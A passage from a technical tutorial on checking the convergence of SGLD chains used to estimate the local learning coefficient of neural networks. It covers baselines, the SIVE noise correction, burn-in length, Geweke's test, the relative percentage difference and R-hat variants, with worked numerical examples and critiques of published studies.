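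The same average losses support a rising or a falling trend in the estimate, depending on the baseline. When Cai used the lowest loss on each chain's own path as the baseline, the estimate fell from 117 at epoch 40 to 91 at epoch 100. With the lowest loss found around the final checkpoint, it fell from 503 to 91.

Studies of training dynamics nevertheless rely on estimates at checkpoints like these. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not local minima and are surprised that the procedure works there at all. They report stable estimates throughout training if the pull is strong enough, and leave the explanation as an open problem. The linear calculation explains part of this stability, because the slope's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/γ. But Lau and colleagues warn that a very large γ overwhelms the loss gradient and makes the sampler insensitive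 to the local geometry.

Negative estimates can also occur at a true local minimum, if the chain moves into a nearby region with lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger pull towards w*, and note that the first two may keep the chain from exploring enough. The trace helps to tell the possible causes of a negative estimate apart. If the loss slopes at w*, the expected loss starts to fall at once in every chain. A move to a lower region tends to happen later, at a different step in each chain, while an error in a shared baseline shifts all the traces by the same amount from the first draw.

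### Separating movement from observation noise

The fluctuations in a trace could in principle serve as a second estimate of the LLC. Toru Imai proved in 2019 that, under the usual assumptions of singular learning theory, (nβ)² times the variance of the loss under the posterior converges to the learning coefficient. Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so this estimate needs no baseline. But the recorded losses vary more than the true loss does. The law of total variance splits their variance into two parts:

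Var(recorded loss) = Var(L(w)) + average over w of Var(recorded loss | w)

The variation in a loss trace comes partly from the movement of the weights and partly from observation noise. A single reading per step cannot separate the two without further assumptions, because both the weights and the mini-batch change between readings. Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) instead takes several readings at the same weights.

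1. Decide in advance which steps to keep, for example the last 70% of the chain.
2. At each of these steps, hold the weights fixed and compute the loss on N fresh mini-batches. Use other mini-batches for the gradients that move the chain.
3. Store the mean of the N losses and their sample variance s².
4. After the run, compute the variance of the stored means across steps. This contains the movement of the weights plus the noise that remains after averaging N readings.
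5. Estimate the remaining noise by averaging s²/N over the same steps, and subtract it.
6. Multiply the result by (nβ)².

Cai proves that for any fixed path of weights, the expected value of the corrected estimate is exactly the scaled variance of the true loss along that path, even if the chain hasn't converged. The evaluation mini-batches must be independent of each other and of the chain's movement, which rules out an ordinary loss trace, where the same mini-batch supplies both the loss and the gradient. The corrected estimate can be negative by chance, and setting negative values to zero biases it upward, especially when N is small.

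In Cai's toy experiment on u², the artificial noise left after averaging N = 64 readings adds 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the scaled variance. SIVE reduced the variance estimate from 6.83 to 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.036 over five trials, and the exact value for a chain with this step size is 0.554. For u²v², SIVE reduced the estimate from 6.68 to 0.431. No exact value is available for that chain, but the localized posterior gives 0.425.

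The correction also changed the results for the five MNIST networks. Each reading of the loss averaged 512 mini-batches of 64 examples.

| Epoch | Uncorrected variance estimate | SIVE | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell by 242 on average, while the corrected one rose by 48. The two moved in opposite directions in all five networks. Shrinking observation noise during training hid the rise in the uncorrected estimate.

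At epoch 40, noise contributed about 621 to the variance, even though each reading used 32,768 examples. An ordinary loss trace, recorded on the 1,024 examples that Cai used for each gradient, would have 32 times as much noise variance, close to 20,000, compared with 180 from the movement of the weights. Mini-batch noise would therefore make up more than 99% of the trace's variance. This doesn't bias the average loss, but it makes the width of the band almost useless for judging how the chain is moving. It also weakens R-hat, which compares the variance between chains with the variance within them.

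The MNIST result supports only tentative conclusions because it comes from one author, one small architecture and one dataset, and the reversal depends on the strength of the pull. Cai repeated the measurement at four neighbourhood widths. At the two narrowest, the uncorrected estimate fell and the corrected one rose. At the next width, the uncorrected estimate hardly changed on average, and at the widest, both rose. The corrected value at epoch 40 ranged from 65 to 840 across the four widths. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss change that the slope at w* predicts, the average late rise disappeared at every width, so the rise is not clear evidence of a change in degeneracy.

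The correction also leaves the sampler unchanged, since it only removes noise from the readings. At twice the step size, SIVE gave 0.631 on the toy loss u², close to the exact 0.617 for that chain but further from the 0.5 of the localized posterior, because the chain samples too wide a distribution.

At 32,768 examples per step, repeated evaluations also take more than half the computation of a full pass over MNIST's 60,000 training examples, and a full pass would have no observation noise to correct. Repeated evaluations make more sense for datasets too large for a full pass at each draw.

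### What a flat trace cannot show

A flat trace rules out only drifts large enough to see through the noise. With the mini-batches of 500 from the earlier example, each reading is typically off by about 320 in the units of the estimate. This noise alone gives the difference between the averages of two successive blocks of 2,000 draws a random error of about 10, so a chain could drift by that much between blocks without anyone noticing.

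A level trace can also mean that the chain has barely moved. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that too small a step size can freeze the sampler and give an LLC estimate near zero. In the toy chain on u², lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ reduces the expected estimate after 1,000 steps to 0.001. The trace would be level because the weights are still almost exactly at w*, and only a larger step size or a longer run would show that 0.001 is wrong.

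A nearly frozen chain can also give too high a value if it starts above the minimum. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the scaled loss in Cai's chains on u²v² averaged 3.3 above the true minimum, compared with 0.43 under the localized posterior. Without the injected noise, the scaled loss would fall from 16 to about 2.4 over the 100,000 steps, but by only 0.03 over the last thousand, so the end of the trace would look level.

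Even when a chain has settled, its estimate depends on its settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when only the step size and the strength of the pull toward the trained weights changed. Each of those settings could in principle produce a level trace, so a level trace is not enough to choose between them. It also doesn't show that the chain has explored beyond the region it reached.

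Finally, a chain may be sampling the wrong distribution. With some samplers the loss visibly diverges, but with others it settles at the wrong value. If a coding error doubled the variance of the injected noise in the toy chain, the average would double from 0.526 to 1.05 and the trace would be just as flat. The size of the fluctuations would reveal the error, because the variance of the scaled loss would be about twice its mean, whereas in a correct chain the two are nearly equal.

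## How many early steps should be discarded?

A chain starts at w*, so its early draws pull the estimate down. Burn-in removes these draws, but some remain in the average if it is too short, and few draws are left to average if it takes up most of the run.

### Why the minimum is a poor starting point

Discarding early steps, or burn-in, comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of random-walk sampling methods that includes SGLD. In the textbook case, the chain starts at an improbable point. Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* shows a chain that starts ten standard deviations from the mean and takes several hundred steps to reach the region of high probability. Geyer considers burn-in mostly unnecessary because it is only one way to find a good starting point. Another is to start at a peak of the distribution, provided the region around the peak has appreciable probability.

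An LLC chain starts at w*, where the localized posterior has its highest density if w* is a minimum. In many dimensions, however, the region near this peak has so little volume that it contains almost none of the probability, so most draws lie farther out, as *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) explains. *Data analysis recipes* (2017) accordingly recommends starting at a typical point, ideally not at the optimum. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), the early phase should bring the chain to where the log density is close to its expected value. In LLC estimation, the chain has to measure that expected value, apart from the contribution of the pull towards w*.

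Under the gamma approximation from the previous section, the scaled excess loss has mean λ and standard deviation √λ, so a chain that starts at zero starts √λ standard deviations below the mean. That distance is only 0.7 standard deviations for λ = 1/2, which is unremarkable, but it is 32 for λ = 1,000, about three times as far out as in Geyer's example.

Geyer also argues that the bias from a bad start shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n draws, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so the bias is negligible in a long enough run. This is true, but an LLC chain may need to be very long before the bias is negligible. For example, 2,000 directions with r = 0.999 together contribute 1,000 to the estimate. By the relaxation formula, a single chain that keeps every draw has an expected shortfall of about 500,000/n and a random error of about 1,000/√n, ignoring observation noise. The two are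 equal at n = 250,000. With 4,000 steps and no burn-in, the shortfall is 125, and discarding the first 2,500 steps reduces it to about 2. Running more chains without burn-in would reduce the random error but not the shortfall.

### What the retained draws contain

Carroll and colleagues discarded 2,500 of their 4,000 steps. The table gives the share of a direction's settled contribution that different averages include.

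| r | All 4,000 steps | Steps 2,500 to 4,000 | Step 4,000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 87.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 31% | 48% | 55% |
| 0.99999 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 7.7% |

Burn-in makes the most difference for directions that settle during the run but not at its beginning, such as the one with r = 0.999. It does little for the direction with r = 0.99999, which has barely begun to settle by step 4,000. Even keeping only the last draw would raise its share to just 7.7%, so that direction needs a longer chain.

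Software defaults can be much shorter. In the first version of devinterp, Timaeus set the default to 100 draws with no burn-in, which would include only about 9% of the contribution from a direction with r = 0.999. The sampler warns the user if the burn-in is shorter than the number of draws. This threshold matches an old rule of thumb from Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin, who advised discarding the first half of each chain. In *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Roy (2019) rejects that rule because it wastes too many draws. Neither position accounts for how quickly the chain settles. For r = 0.999, discarding half the chain removes too few steps from a 200-step chain and far more than necessary from a million-step chain.

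### Geweke's test

A more formal approach is to test whether the retained draws still have a trend. Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*, proposed diagnostics for a single chain, and the one now known as Geweke's test compares the mean of the first 10% of the draws with the mean of the last 50%:

z = (mean_A − mean_B) / √( S_A/n_A + S_B/n_B )

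A is the early window and B is the late one, and they contain n_A and n_B draws. If the chain has settled and the windows are far enough apart to be nearly independent, z is approximately standard normal, so it should fall outside −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. If the loss is still rising, z is negative.

S_A and S_B account for autocorrelation, the correlation between draws at different steps. For independent draws, S would simply be their variance. For correlated draws it is

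S = variance × (1 + 2 × sum of the autocorrelations at all lags)

Statisticians call S the spectral density at frequency zero. In the toy chain with r = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 9.5 for the loss, so using the plain variance would make z about three times too large, and the test would often reject a settled chain.

Estimating S requires choosing how many lags to include, which is controlled in the software by a setting called the spectral window. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) notes that the result is very sensitive to this choice. One reason is that a slow drift looks like a correlation over long lags, so an estimate of S that includes those lags counts part of the drift as noise, which makes z smaller.

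Even with an accurate S, z measures how clearly a difference stands out from the noise, not how large it is. If S is the same in both windows, the standard error is √(12·S/n) for n draws in total. For a fixed difference Δ between the window means, the size of z is therefore

|z| = Δ · √( n/(12·S) )

and grows with the square root of the chain length. Suppose the mean loss differs by 0.001 between the windows, and single readings are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then |z| is 1.1 with 1,500 draws, 2.2 with 6,000 and 11 with 150,000. The chain passes at first and later fails badly, although the difference is the same. At nβ = 30, that difference changes the estimate by only 0.03.

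Passing the test is weak evidence too. Roy ran two samplers for 1,000 steps each on a simple exponential distribution. One mixed well, but the other got stuck repeatedly, and its draws were still clearly correlated 50 steps apart. Both passed, and the sampler that got stuck had the smaller z-score (0.605, against 0.733). Observation noise can also mask a drift. With the mini-batches of 500 from the earlier example, 1,500 draws give a standard error of about 29 in the units of the estimate, so a difference of 50 between the windows would usually pass.

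In the discussion printed with Geweke's *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, Nicholas Polson and Gareth Roberts warned that the test can also wrongly indicate convergence if the monitored quantity starts near its true value while the chain is still far from its long-run distribution. A chain started at a true minimum with a large LLC is fairly safe from this because its loss starts well below the long-run average. A chain started from a checkpoint partway through training is at greater risk. In Cai's MNIST networks at epoch 8, the chains' average loss was only about 0.0003 below the loss at the starting point, so a comparison of early and late losses could suggest convergence however far the weights still had to move.

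Some statisticians use the test to choose the burn-in. *Bayesian Model-Averaged Benchmark Dose Analysis Via Reparameterized Quantal-Response Models* (2014) compares the first 10% of the chain with the last 50%, then the first 20% if that fails, and discards the portion at which the test passes. If all three attempts fail, the procedure restarts with a new random seed. Restarting would be risky for LLC chains because a slow drift would appear under every seed, and repeating the run until one passes would select a chain whose random fluctuations happened to cancel the drift.

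### The relative percentage difference

Carroll and colleagues tried Geweke's test on their transformers and found it too sensitive to trends that made little practical difference. They proposed the relative percentage difference (RPD) instead, which uses the same two windows but divides by the overall mean:

RPD = 100% × ( mean of last 50% − mean of first 10% ) / overall mean

It has no standard error, so it does not grow with chain length when the difference is fixed.

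Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains per checkpoint. They discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain, then took 1,500 draws, one per step, with mini-batches of 1,024, so the early window is the first 150 draws and the late window is the last 750. They chose the burn-in by looking at loss traces and checked it with Geweke's test, the RPD and R-hat. The RPD was below 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% at 22, and the exceptions were checkpoints whose traces also looked less settled. The Geweke values were far outside −2 to 2 for most chains, but they attributed this to tiny trends among tightly clustered draws and disregarded the values.

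They had good reason not to reject a chain on its z-score alone, since the score can be large when the drift is negligible. But ignoring the scores discards information. If the standard errors were about right, large scores mean that the average loss was still moving. The standard errors may instead have been too small. In a direction with r = 0.999, a fluctuation in the loss takes hundreds of steps to fade, and a window of 150 draws is too short to measure correlations that long. Gelman and Rubin similarly argued, in the discussion of Geweke's paper, that a single chain can have long-range dependence that nobody can detect from that chain. In either case, 1,500 draws are few compared with the time the slower directions take to move.

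The RPD also measures only how much the mean changed during the run, which can be far less than the change still to come. Suppose a network has 300 directions that settle quickly and 300 with r = 0.99999, and the pull is negligible. The settled estimate would be 300. Over steps 2,500 to 4,000, the expected estimate is 159 and its RPD is 1.9%. This network would count among the checkpoints below 2%, even though its estimate is little more than half the settled value.

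### A percentage of what?

Carroll and colleagues do not specify whether the means in the RPD are of the loss or of the LLC estimate. Their discussion of the RPD alongside loss traces suggests the loss, but they introduce it because of "minimal practical differences in LLC estimates", which suggests the estimate.

The two percentages can be very different, because the baseline is part of the average loss but not of the estimate. Suppose the average loss is 1.0, nβ = 30 and λ̂ = 3. The excess loss is then 3/30 = 0.1, and the baseline is 0.9. A 1% drift in the loss is 0.01, which nβ turns into 0.3, or 10% of the estimate. In general,

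drift in λ̂ (%) = drift in loss (%) × average loss / excess loss

If λ̂ were 100 with the same nβ and baseline, the excess loss would be 3.3 and the average loss 4.2, so a 1% drift in the loss would be only a 1.3% drift in the estimate. The ambiguity therefore matters little for networks with large estimates at a small nβ, but a great deal when the excess loss is a small part of the total. Subtracting the baseline before calculating the percentage easily avoids it.

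### How a fixed burn-in can create a trend

Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every checkpoint "to allow fair comparison", and acknowledged that some checkpoints might be underconverged as a result. As noted earlier, if the chains settle at different speeds, the shortfalls in their estimates don't cancel when the checkpoints are compared.

Suppose 100 directions have r = 0.999 at one checkpoint. Later in training their curvature is a tenth as large, so r is 0.9999. Under the localized posterior they contribute about 50 to the estimate at both checkpoints. With draws from steps 2,500 to 4,000, they contribute 49.9 at the first and 23.8 at the second. A plot of the LLC over training would show a fall of 26, all of it due to the length of the chain. The RPD of these directions' contribution would be about 24% at the second checkpoint, which would reveal the problem unless many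 other directions that had already settled lowered the overall RPD.

Carroll and colleagues trained each transformer on sequences from M different regression tasks. Networks trained on few tasks ended up memorizing them, while those trained on many learned ridge regression, a general method. The traces that had clearly not settled came from the final checkpoints of runs with small M. The researchers use these same checkpoints to argue that the memorizing solution becomes more complex as M grows, until its estimated LLC exceeds that of ridge regression.

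If the loss in those chains was still rising, the estimates for small M are too low. The true LLC would then rise less steeply with M than the plotted one and might exceed that of ridge regression at a smaller M. The reported trend may still hold, since the measured drifts were mostly small and the shortfall may be too. Longer chains at the small-M checkpoints would settle whether it does. The study also found that the estimate falls towards the end of training for every M. Slow settling could exaggerate that fall in the small-M runs, but is less likely to explain it in the others, whose traces mostly looked stable.

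A fair comparison requires the same nβ and γ at every checkpoint, because these define the distribution that the chain should sample. The burn-in and the number of steps do not affect that distribution, so in principle each checkpoint could have as many steps as it needs. However, when the pull is as weak as γ = 0.01, a longer chain moves farther along flat directions and covers a larger neighbourhood. If there is enough compute, it is therefore safer to run every checkpoint for as long as the slowest one needs.

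### No verified rule for stopping

Ideally, a theorem would give the burn-in. Roy describes one such method, which discards steps until the distribution of the chain's position is provably within 0.01 of the target in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event). In his exponential example, the well-mixing sampler takes 7 steps to get that close. The method needs a proven bound on how fast the chain converges, and the usual convergence proofs don't supply one for LLC chains. An SGLD chain with a fixed step size may also never come within 0.01 of the target, since it settles into a slightly different distribution.

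*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) uses SGLD and its full-gradient version to predict the test error of neural networks. It states that "we know of no sufficient criterion for convergence", and its experiments stop each chain when a very slow running mean of the loss no longer decreases. Those chains start at weights drawn from a wide Gaussian, where the loss is high, so the loss falls as they settle. In an LLC chain, which starts at a minimum, the loss rises instead.

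The difference in direction also changes the effect of stopping too early. In that paper, stopping early leaves the average loss too high, which increases the main sum in the bound on the test error, so the error is on the cautious side. For an LLC chain, the equivalent rule would be to stop when a slow running mean no longer increases. Stopping too early would then make the estimate too low, and the network would look simpler than it is.

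### Two direct checks

The first check is to average the chain after discarding different numbers of early steps, which needs no further sampling if the run saved every loss. For the 2,000 directions with r = 0.999 and a chain of 4,000 steps, the expected estimate is 875 with nothing discarded, 947 after discarding 500 steps, 978 after 1,000, 996 after 2,000 and 998 after 2,500. It levels off at around 2,000 steps, which is a reasonable burn-in. Discarding many more makes the estimate from an actual chain noisy, because few draws remain.

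If the curve is still rising at the end, the chain is too short, but the chain can also be too short when the curve looks flat. In the network with 300 fast and 300 slow directions, the settled value is 300, but discarding the first 3,500 steps raises the estimate only from about 156 to 161. Noise could easily hide that rise.

Doubling the chain length is a stronger check. The burn-in should double too, so that the retained draws also come from later in the run. For the same 600 directions, this gives:

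| Steps | Discarded | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,500 | 159 |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 168 |
| 16,000 | 10,000 | 184 |
| 32,000 | 20,000 | 211 |
| 64,000 | 40,000 | 246 |
| 128,000 | 80,000 | 281 |
| 256,000 | 160,000 | 297 |
| 512,000 | 320,000 | 300 |

The first doubling raises the estimate by almost 6%, three times the RPD of the original run. The second raises it by 16, more than the first did, so the chain is not close to settling. Detecting changes of this size requires enough draws and chains to keep the random error well below them, and the runs should share an accurate baseline.

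For a slow direction, doubling the step size ε has nearly the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Carroll and colleagues looked for a range of ε over which the estimate stayed level, which partly tests burn-in. Their sweep used shorter chains, with 500 discarded steps and 1,000 draws. But a larger ε also changes the distribution that the chain settles into, so a change in the estimate is harder to interpret than one caused by lengthening the chain.

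Doubling the chain length can still miss very slow directions. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, 300 directions with a curvature of 0.001 would contribute about 112 to the estimate under the localized posterior. But they add only about 0.7 in a 4,000-step chain and about 1.5 in an 8,000-step chain, a change too small to distinguish from noise in most runs.

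## Do separate chains agree, and what does agreement prove?

The checks so far work on one chain at a time, but we can also compare the averages of several chains. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives four to eight chains as typical for LLC estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran only one chain per estimate, to save compute for more network architectures, so this check cannot be applied to their estimates.

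The usual measure of agreement is R-hat, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It compares how far apart the chains' averages are with how much each chain fluctuates.

### R-hat by hand

Suppose four chains each record four values of the scaled excess loss:

| Chain | Draws | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 11, 11, 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 11, 9, 12, 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 11, 10, 8, 11 | 10 | 2 |
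| 4 | 14, 14, 13, 11 | 13 | 2 |

The within-chain variance W is the average of the four variances, which is 2. The between-chain variance B is the variance of the four means. These average 11 and differ from it by −1, 0, −1 and 2, so B = (1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. R-hat is

R̂ = √( (W + B)/W ) = √( 1 + B/W )

which is √2 ≈ 1.41 here. When the chains agree, B is small compared with W and R-hat is close to 1.

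*Nested R̂* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) uses this form. Many other papers include the number of draws N as a factor in B and replace the 1 under the root with (N − 1)/N. That version gives 1.32 for these chains, but the two versions are practically equal for chains of a thousand draws.

In this form, R-hat does not detect drift that all chains share. If each of the four chains recorded the values 1, 2, 3, 4, their means would be identical and R-hat would be exactly 1. Split R-hat can detect this drift because it cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. The first halves each have a mean of 1.5 and the second halves 3.5, so B = 8/7, W = 1/2 and split R-hat is 1.81.

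### Ranks and folding

In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found two more cases where split R-hat fails. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws each and repeated this 1,000 times. In one test, one chain had only a third of the variance of the others. In the other, the draws came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, and one chain was shifted by two units. Split R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in both tests, and they proposed an improved version.

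1. Pool the draws from all chains and replace each draw by its rank.
2. Convert each rank to the value that a draw of that rank would have in a normal sample.
3. Compute split R-hat on these values.
4. Repeat the procedure on each draw's distance from the pooled median. This step, called folding, picks up chains that have the same centre but different spreads.
5. Report the larger of the two results.

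Ranking is useful for loss traces because they can contain spikes. One enormous reading in a chain of N draws raises both B and W, and as it grows, R-hat approaches √(1 + 1/N) however much the other chains disagree. For 1,500 draws, that limit is 1.0003. After ranking, the spike counts only as the largest reading. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a later variant that computes R-hat separately at different quantiles and catches some failures that the other versions miss.

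### Where the thresholds come from

Gelman and Rubin interpreted R-hat as the factor by which the spread of the draws might still shrink if the chains ran forever. Gelman and colleagues later recommended an R-hat of 1.1 as acceptable for most problems. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still uses Gelman and Rubin's interpretation, explaining that at an R-hat of 1.2, the intervals calculated from the chains might be about 20% wider than after full convergence.

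Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, showed how little such cutoffs demand. They relate R-hat to the effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the correlated draws in hand. If m settled chains have a total effective sample size of ESS, the variance of their means is about W · m/ESS. Putting this in place of B gives

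R̂ ≈ √( 1 + m/ESS )

The table applies this formula to common cutoffs. The last column comes from Vats and Knudson's random sample of 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin.

| Cutoff | Effective draws per chain | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 43 |
| 1.05 | 9.8 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 50 | 12 |

In one of Vats and Knudson's examples, three chains of 150 steps reached an R-hat of 1.0053 while the estimated distribution was still far from the true one. They derive the R-hat cutoff from the precision the user wants. For a 95% confidence interval no wider than a tenth of the distribution's standard deviation, they require 1,537 effective draws, which for three chains means an R-hat of about 1.001.

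Vehtari and colleagues recommend an R-hat threshold of 1.01 because they found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge. This can happen when the early steps pull all chains to the centre of the distribution and the chains spread out again only later. LLC chains start at the centre, so they are clustered this way from the first step.

Vehtari and colleagues also ask for at least four chains and an average ESS of at least 50 per half-chain, which corresponds to an R-hat of 1.01 by the formula above. LLC runs can easily fall below that ESS. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives 200 to 1,000 draws per chain as typical. In a direction with r = 0.9, about 9.5 draws of the loss are equivalent to one independent draw, so half of a 200-draw chain has an ESS of about 10.

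No R-hat cutoff corresponds to a fixed accuracy for λ̂, because R-hat measures disagreement between chains relative to the fluctuations within each chain. At an R-hat of 1.1, the standard deviation of the chain means is 0.46 times that of the draws within a chain. Ignoring observation noise, the chain means then have a standard deviation of about 14 when λ = 1,000, or 1.4% of the estimate, and about 0.32 when λ = 1/2, or 65%.

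Carroll and colleagues treat R-hat values "below 1.1 or 1.2" as suitable for their transformers. One of the sources they cite for this, Vats and Knudson, calls 1.1 "much too high". Carroll and colleagues don't report the R-hat values they obtained.

### When every chain starts at w*

Gelman and Rubin justify R-hat by assuming that the starting points are more spread out than the target distribution. The between-chain variance B is then too large at first and falls as the starting points' influence fades. Roy notes that in practice people usually choose starting points ad hoc. In LLC estimation, all chains start at w*, so B is zero at first and has to grow.

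Margossian and colleagues show what is lost. They split the variance of a chain's mean into two parts:

B = variance caused by the starting point + variance caused by the random numbers

The first part, the nonstationary variance, shrinks as the starting points affect the chains less, so it indicates how much bias from the start remains. The second part, the persistent variance, is present even in settled chains and shrinks only as they get longer. If all the chains start at the same point, the nonstationary variance is zero whether or not they have settled.

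For a one-dimensional Gaussian target, Margossian and colleagues calculate how spread out the starting points must be for a low R-hat to imply a small bias. Suppose the starting points are centred three standard deviations from the target's mean, with many chains per starting point. For an R-hat of 1.01 to guarantee a bias below a tenth of a standard deviation, the starting points must have a spread of about 4.2 standard deviations. When λ = 1,000, the loss of an LLC chain starts about 32 standard deviations from its mean, and the starting points have zero spread.

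Vats and Knudson give an example where even a strict R-hat threshold fails. Their target has two equally likely peaks. They started five chains at the same peak, with steps too small to cross easily to the other. After 4,100 steps, their improved R-hat had fallen below the threshold of 1.0016, although no chain had reached the second peak.

LLC chains can pass the R-hat check with a wrong estimate even when there is no second peak. The previous section described a network with 300 fast directions and 300 slow ones with r = 0.99999. If the fast ones have r = 0.9 and 8 chains record the full-data loss from step 2,500 to step 4,000, the expected estimate is 159, while the settled value is 300. R-hat would be about 1.005, or 1.012 with split chains, so the run would easily pass a cutoff of 1.1. The chains agree because they are all equally far from settled, and because each loss is a sum over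 hundreds of directions, so random differences largely average out.

When chains share a starting point, R-hat on the loss can miss slow mixing that R-hat on the weights detects. Along a flat direction, each chain takes its own random walk from w*. After 2,500 steps of burn-in, the chains are much farther apart than any of them moves in the next 1,500 steps, so R-hat for the displacement in that direction is about 3.6.

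### Nested R-hat

Margossian and colleagues developed nested R-hat for runs with hundreds or thousands of short chains. Ordinary R-hat can stay high in such runs even after the chains have settled, because each chain has a small effective sample size. In one of their tests, 512 chains reached the required accuracy with one draw each after burn-in, but R-hat could remain above 1.01 after 1,000 draws.

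Nested R-hat groups the chains into superchains, each containing M chains that start at the same point and use different random numbers, and compares the superchains' means. Averaging over M chains divides the persistent variance by M but leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged, so when M is large, most of any remaining disagreement between the means comes from the starting points.

With one draw per chain, the threshold for nested R-hat is √(1 + 1/M + τ), where M is the number of chains in each superchain and τ is the tolerated nonstationary variance relative to the variance within a superchain. Margossian and colleagues ran 2,048 chains in 16 superchains of 128, with τ = 0.0001, which gives a threshold of about 1.004. On five of six test distributions, runs that passed had errors close to those expected from settled chains. On the sixth, which had two well-separated peaks, the chains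 failed to converge and nested R-hat stayed high.

A standard LLC run starts every chain from w*, so the chains form a single superchain. The formula for the variance between K superchains divides by K − 1, so with K = 1 it gives 0/0 and is undefined. Running more chains from w* would make the average more precise, but it would not provide a second starting point for comparison.

### Starting from perturbed weights

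One remedy is to add random noise to w* and start several chains from each perturbed copy. Four copies with four chains each would make 16 chains, twice as many as Carroll and colleagues used. However, the size of the perturbation is hard to choose.

Along a direction with curvature h, the localized posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√(nβh + γ), and the starting points should be more spread out than that. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, this means:

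| Curvature h | Steps to settle within 1% | Spread the starting points must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 310 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 31,000 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 1.8 |

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight spreads the starting points enough to test convergence only in directions where h is above about 3.3. Those directions need testing least, because the chain settles in them within about 920 steps.

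To cover a direction with h = 0.1, the noise would have to exceed 0.58 per weight, about 13 times the largest initial weight in a layer with 512 inputs. In a direction with h = 10, that noise would raise the scaled loss by about 50, a hundred times what that direction contributes once a chain has settled, if the loss were still parabolic that far out. More likely, the perturbed network would no longer resemble the trained one, and chains started from it could end up around a different minimum. The chains might then disagree even though those started from w* correctly sample its neighbourhood.

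Small perturbations can still show whether the estimate depends on the exact starting point, for example because a lower region lies close to w*. The sampler in the first version of Timaeus's devinterp pulls the weights towards their initial values, so if a user simply loads perturbed weights, each superchain is pulled towards a different centre and samples a different distribution. The pull should stay centred on w*, and every chain should use L(w*) as its baseline.

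### How observation noise hides disagreement

As the variance split for loss traces implies, observation noise adds its full variance v to W. Averaging over N draws leaves only about v/N in B, which is negligible for long chains. The recorded losses therefore give

R̂ ≈ √( 1 + B/(W + v) )

where B and W are the variances from the movement of the weights. If both are 1, R-hat without noise is 1.41. Mini-batch noise with a variance of 9 reduces it to √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.05, although the chains disagree just as much as before.

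The noise can be much larger than that. In the earlier example with mini-batches of 500 and nβ = 72,400, the noise variance v is about 105,000 in units of the squared estimate, while the movement of the weights contributes only about 1,000 for λ = 1,000. If the chains' estimates have a standard deviation of 100, or 10% of λ, R-hat is 1.05 on the recorded losses and 3.3 on the full-data losses.

In Cai's MNIST networks at epoch 40, mini-batch noise would make up more than 99% of the variance in an ordinary loss trace, enough to lower an R-hat of 1.41 to 1.004. A frozen sampler would also pass the R-hat check, because every chain would record only noise around the same loss.

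The problem is smaller at a low nβ, because v is proportional to (nβ)². If single-example losses again have a standard deviation of 0.1, v is below 0.01 at Carroll and colleagues' nβ of 30 and batch size of 1,024. Ranking and folding don't help when v is large, because the ranks of noisy readings are also noisy.

The remedy is to compute the loss at selected steps on the full dataset, or on one fixed batch shared by all chains, so that the recorded loss changes only when the weights change. A fixed batch should be large, because its loss usually has some slope at w* even where the full-data loss is flat. On a small batch, chains that drift apart along a flat direction would show different losses despite having the same full-data loss. This slope is also a reason to use the fixed-batch loss only for comparing chains and not for the estimate.

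The extra compute depends on how often the user evaluates the loss on the full training set. A chain needs at least a hundred of these evaluations to provide 50 effective draws in each half. A chain of 4,000 steps with batches of 1,024 processes about 4.1 million examples. A hundred evaluations on MNIST's 60,000 training examples add 6 million more, but without gradients. If computing the loss alone takes a third as much compute as computing the loss and its gradient, the evaluations increase the total by about half.

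### What else to compare

Timaeus' *devinterp.slt* package calculates λ̂ separately for every chain. The standard deviation of these values shows how much the chains disagree in the units of the estimate, which R-hat does not. Any report should include both the standard deviation and R-hat. All chains need the same baseline for their estimates to be comparable.

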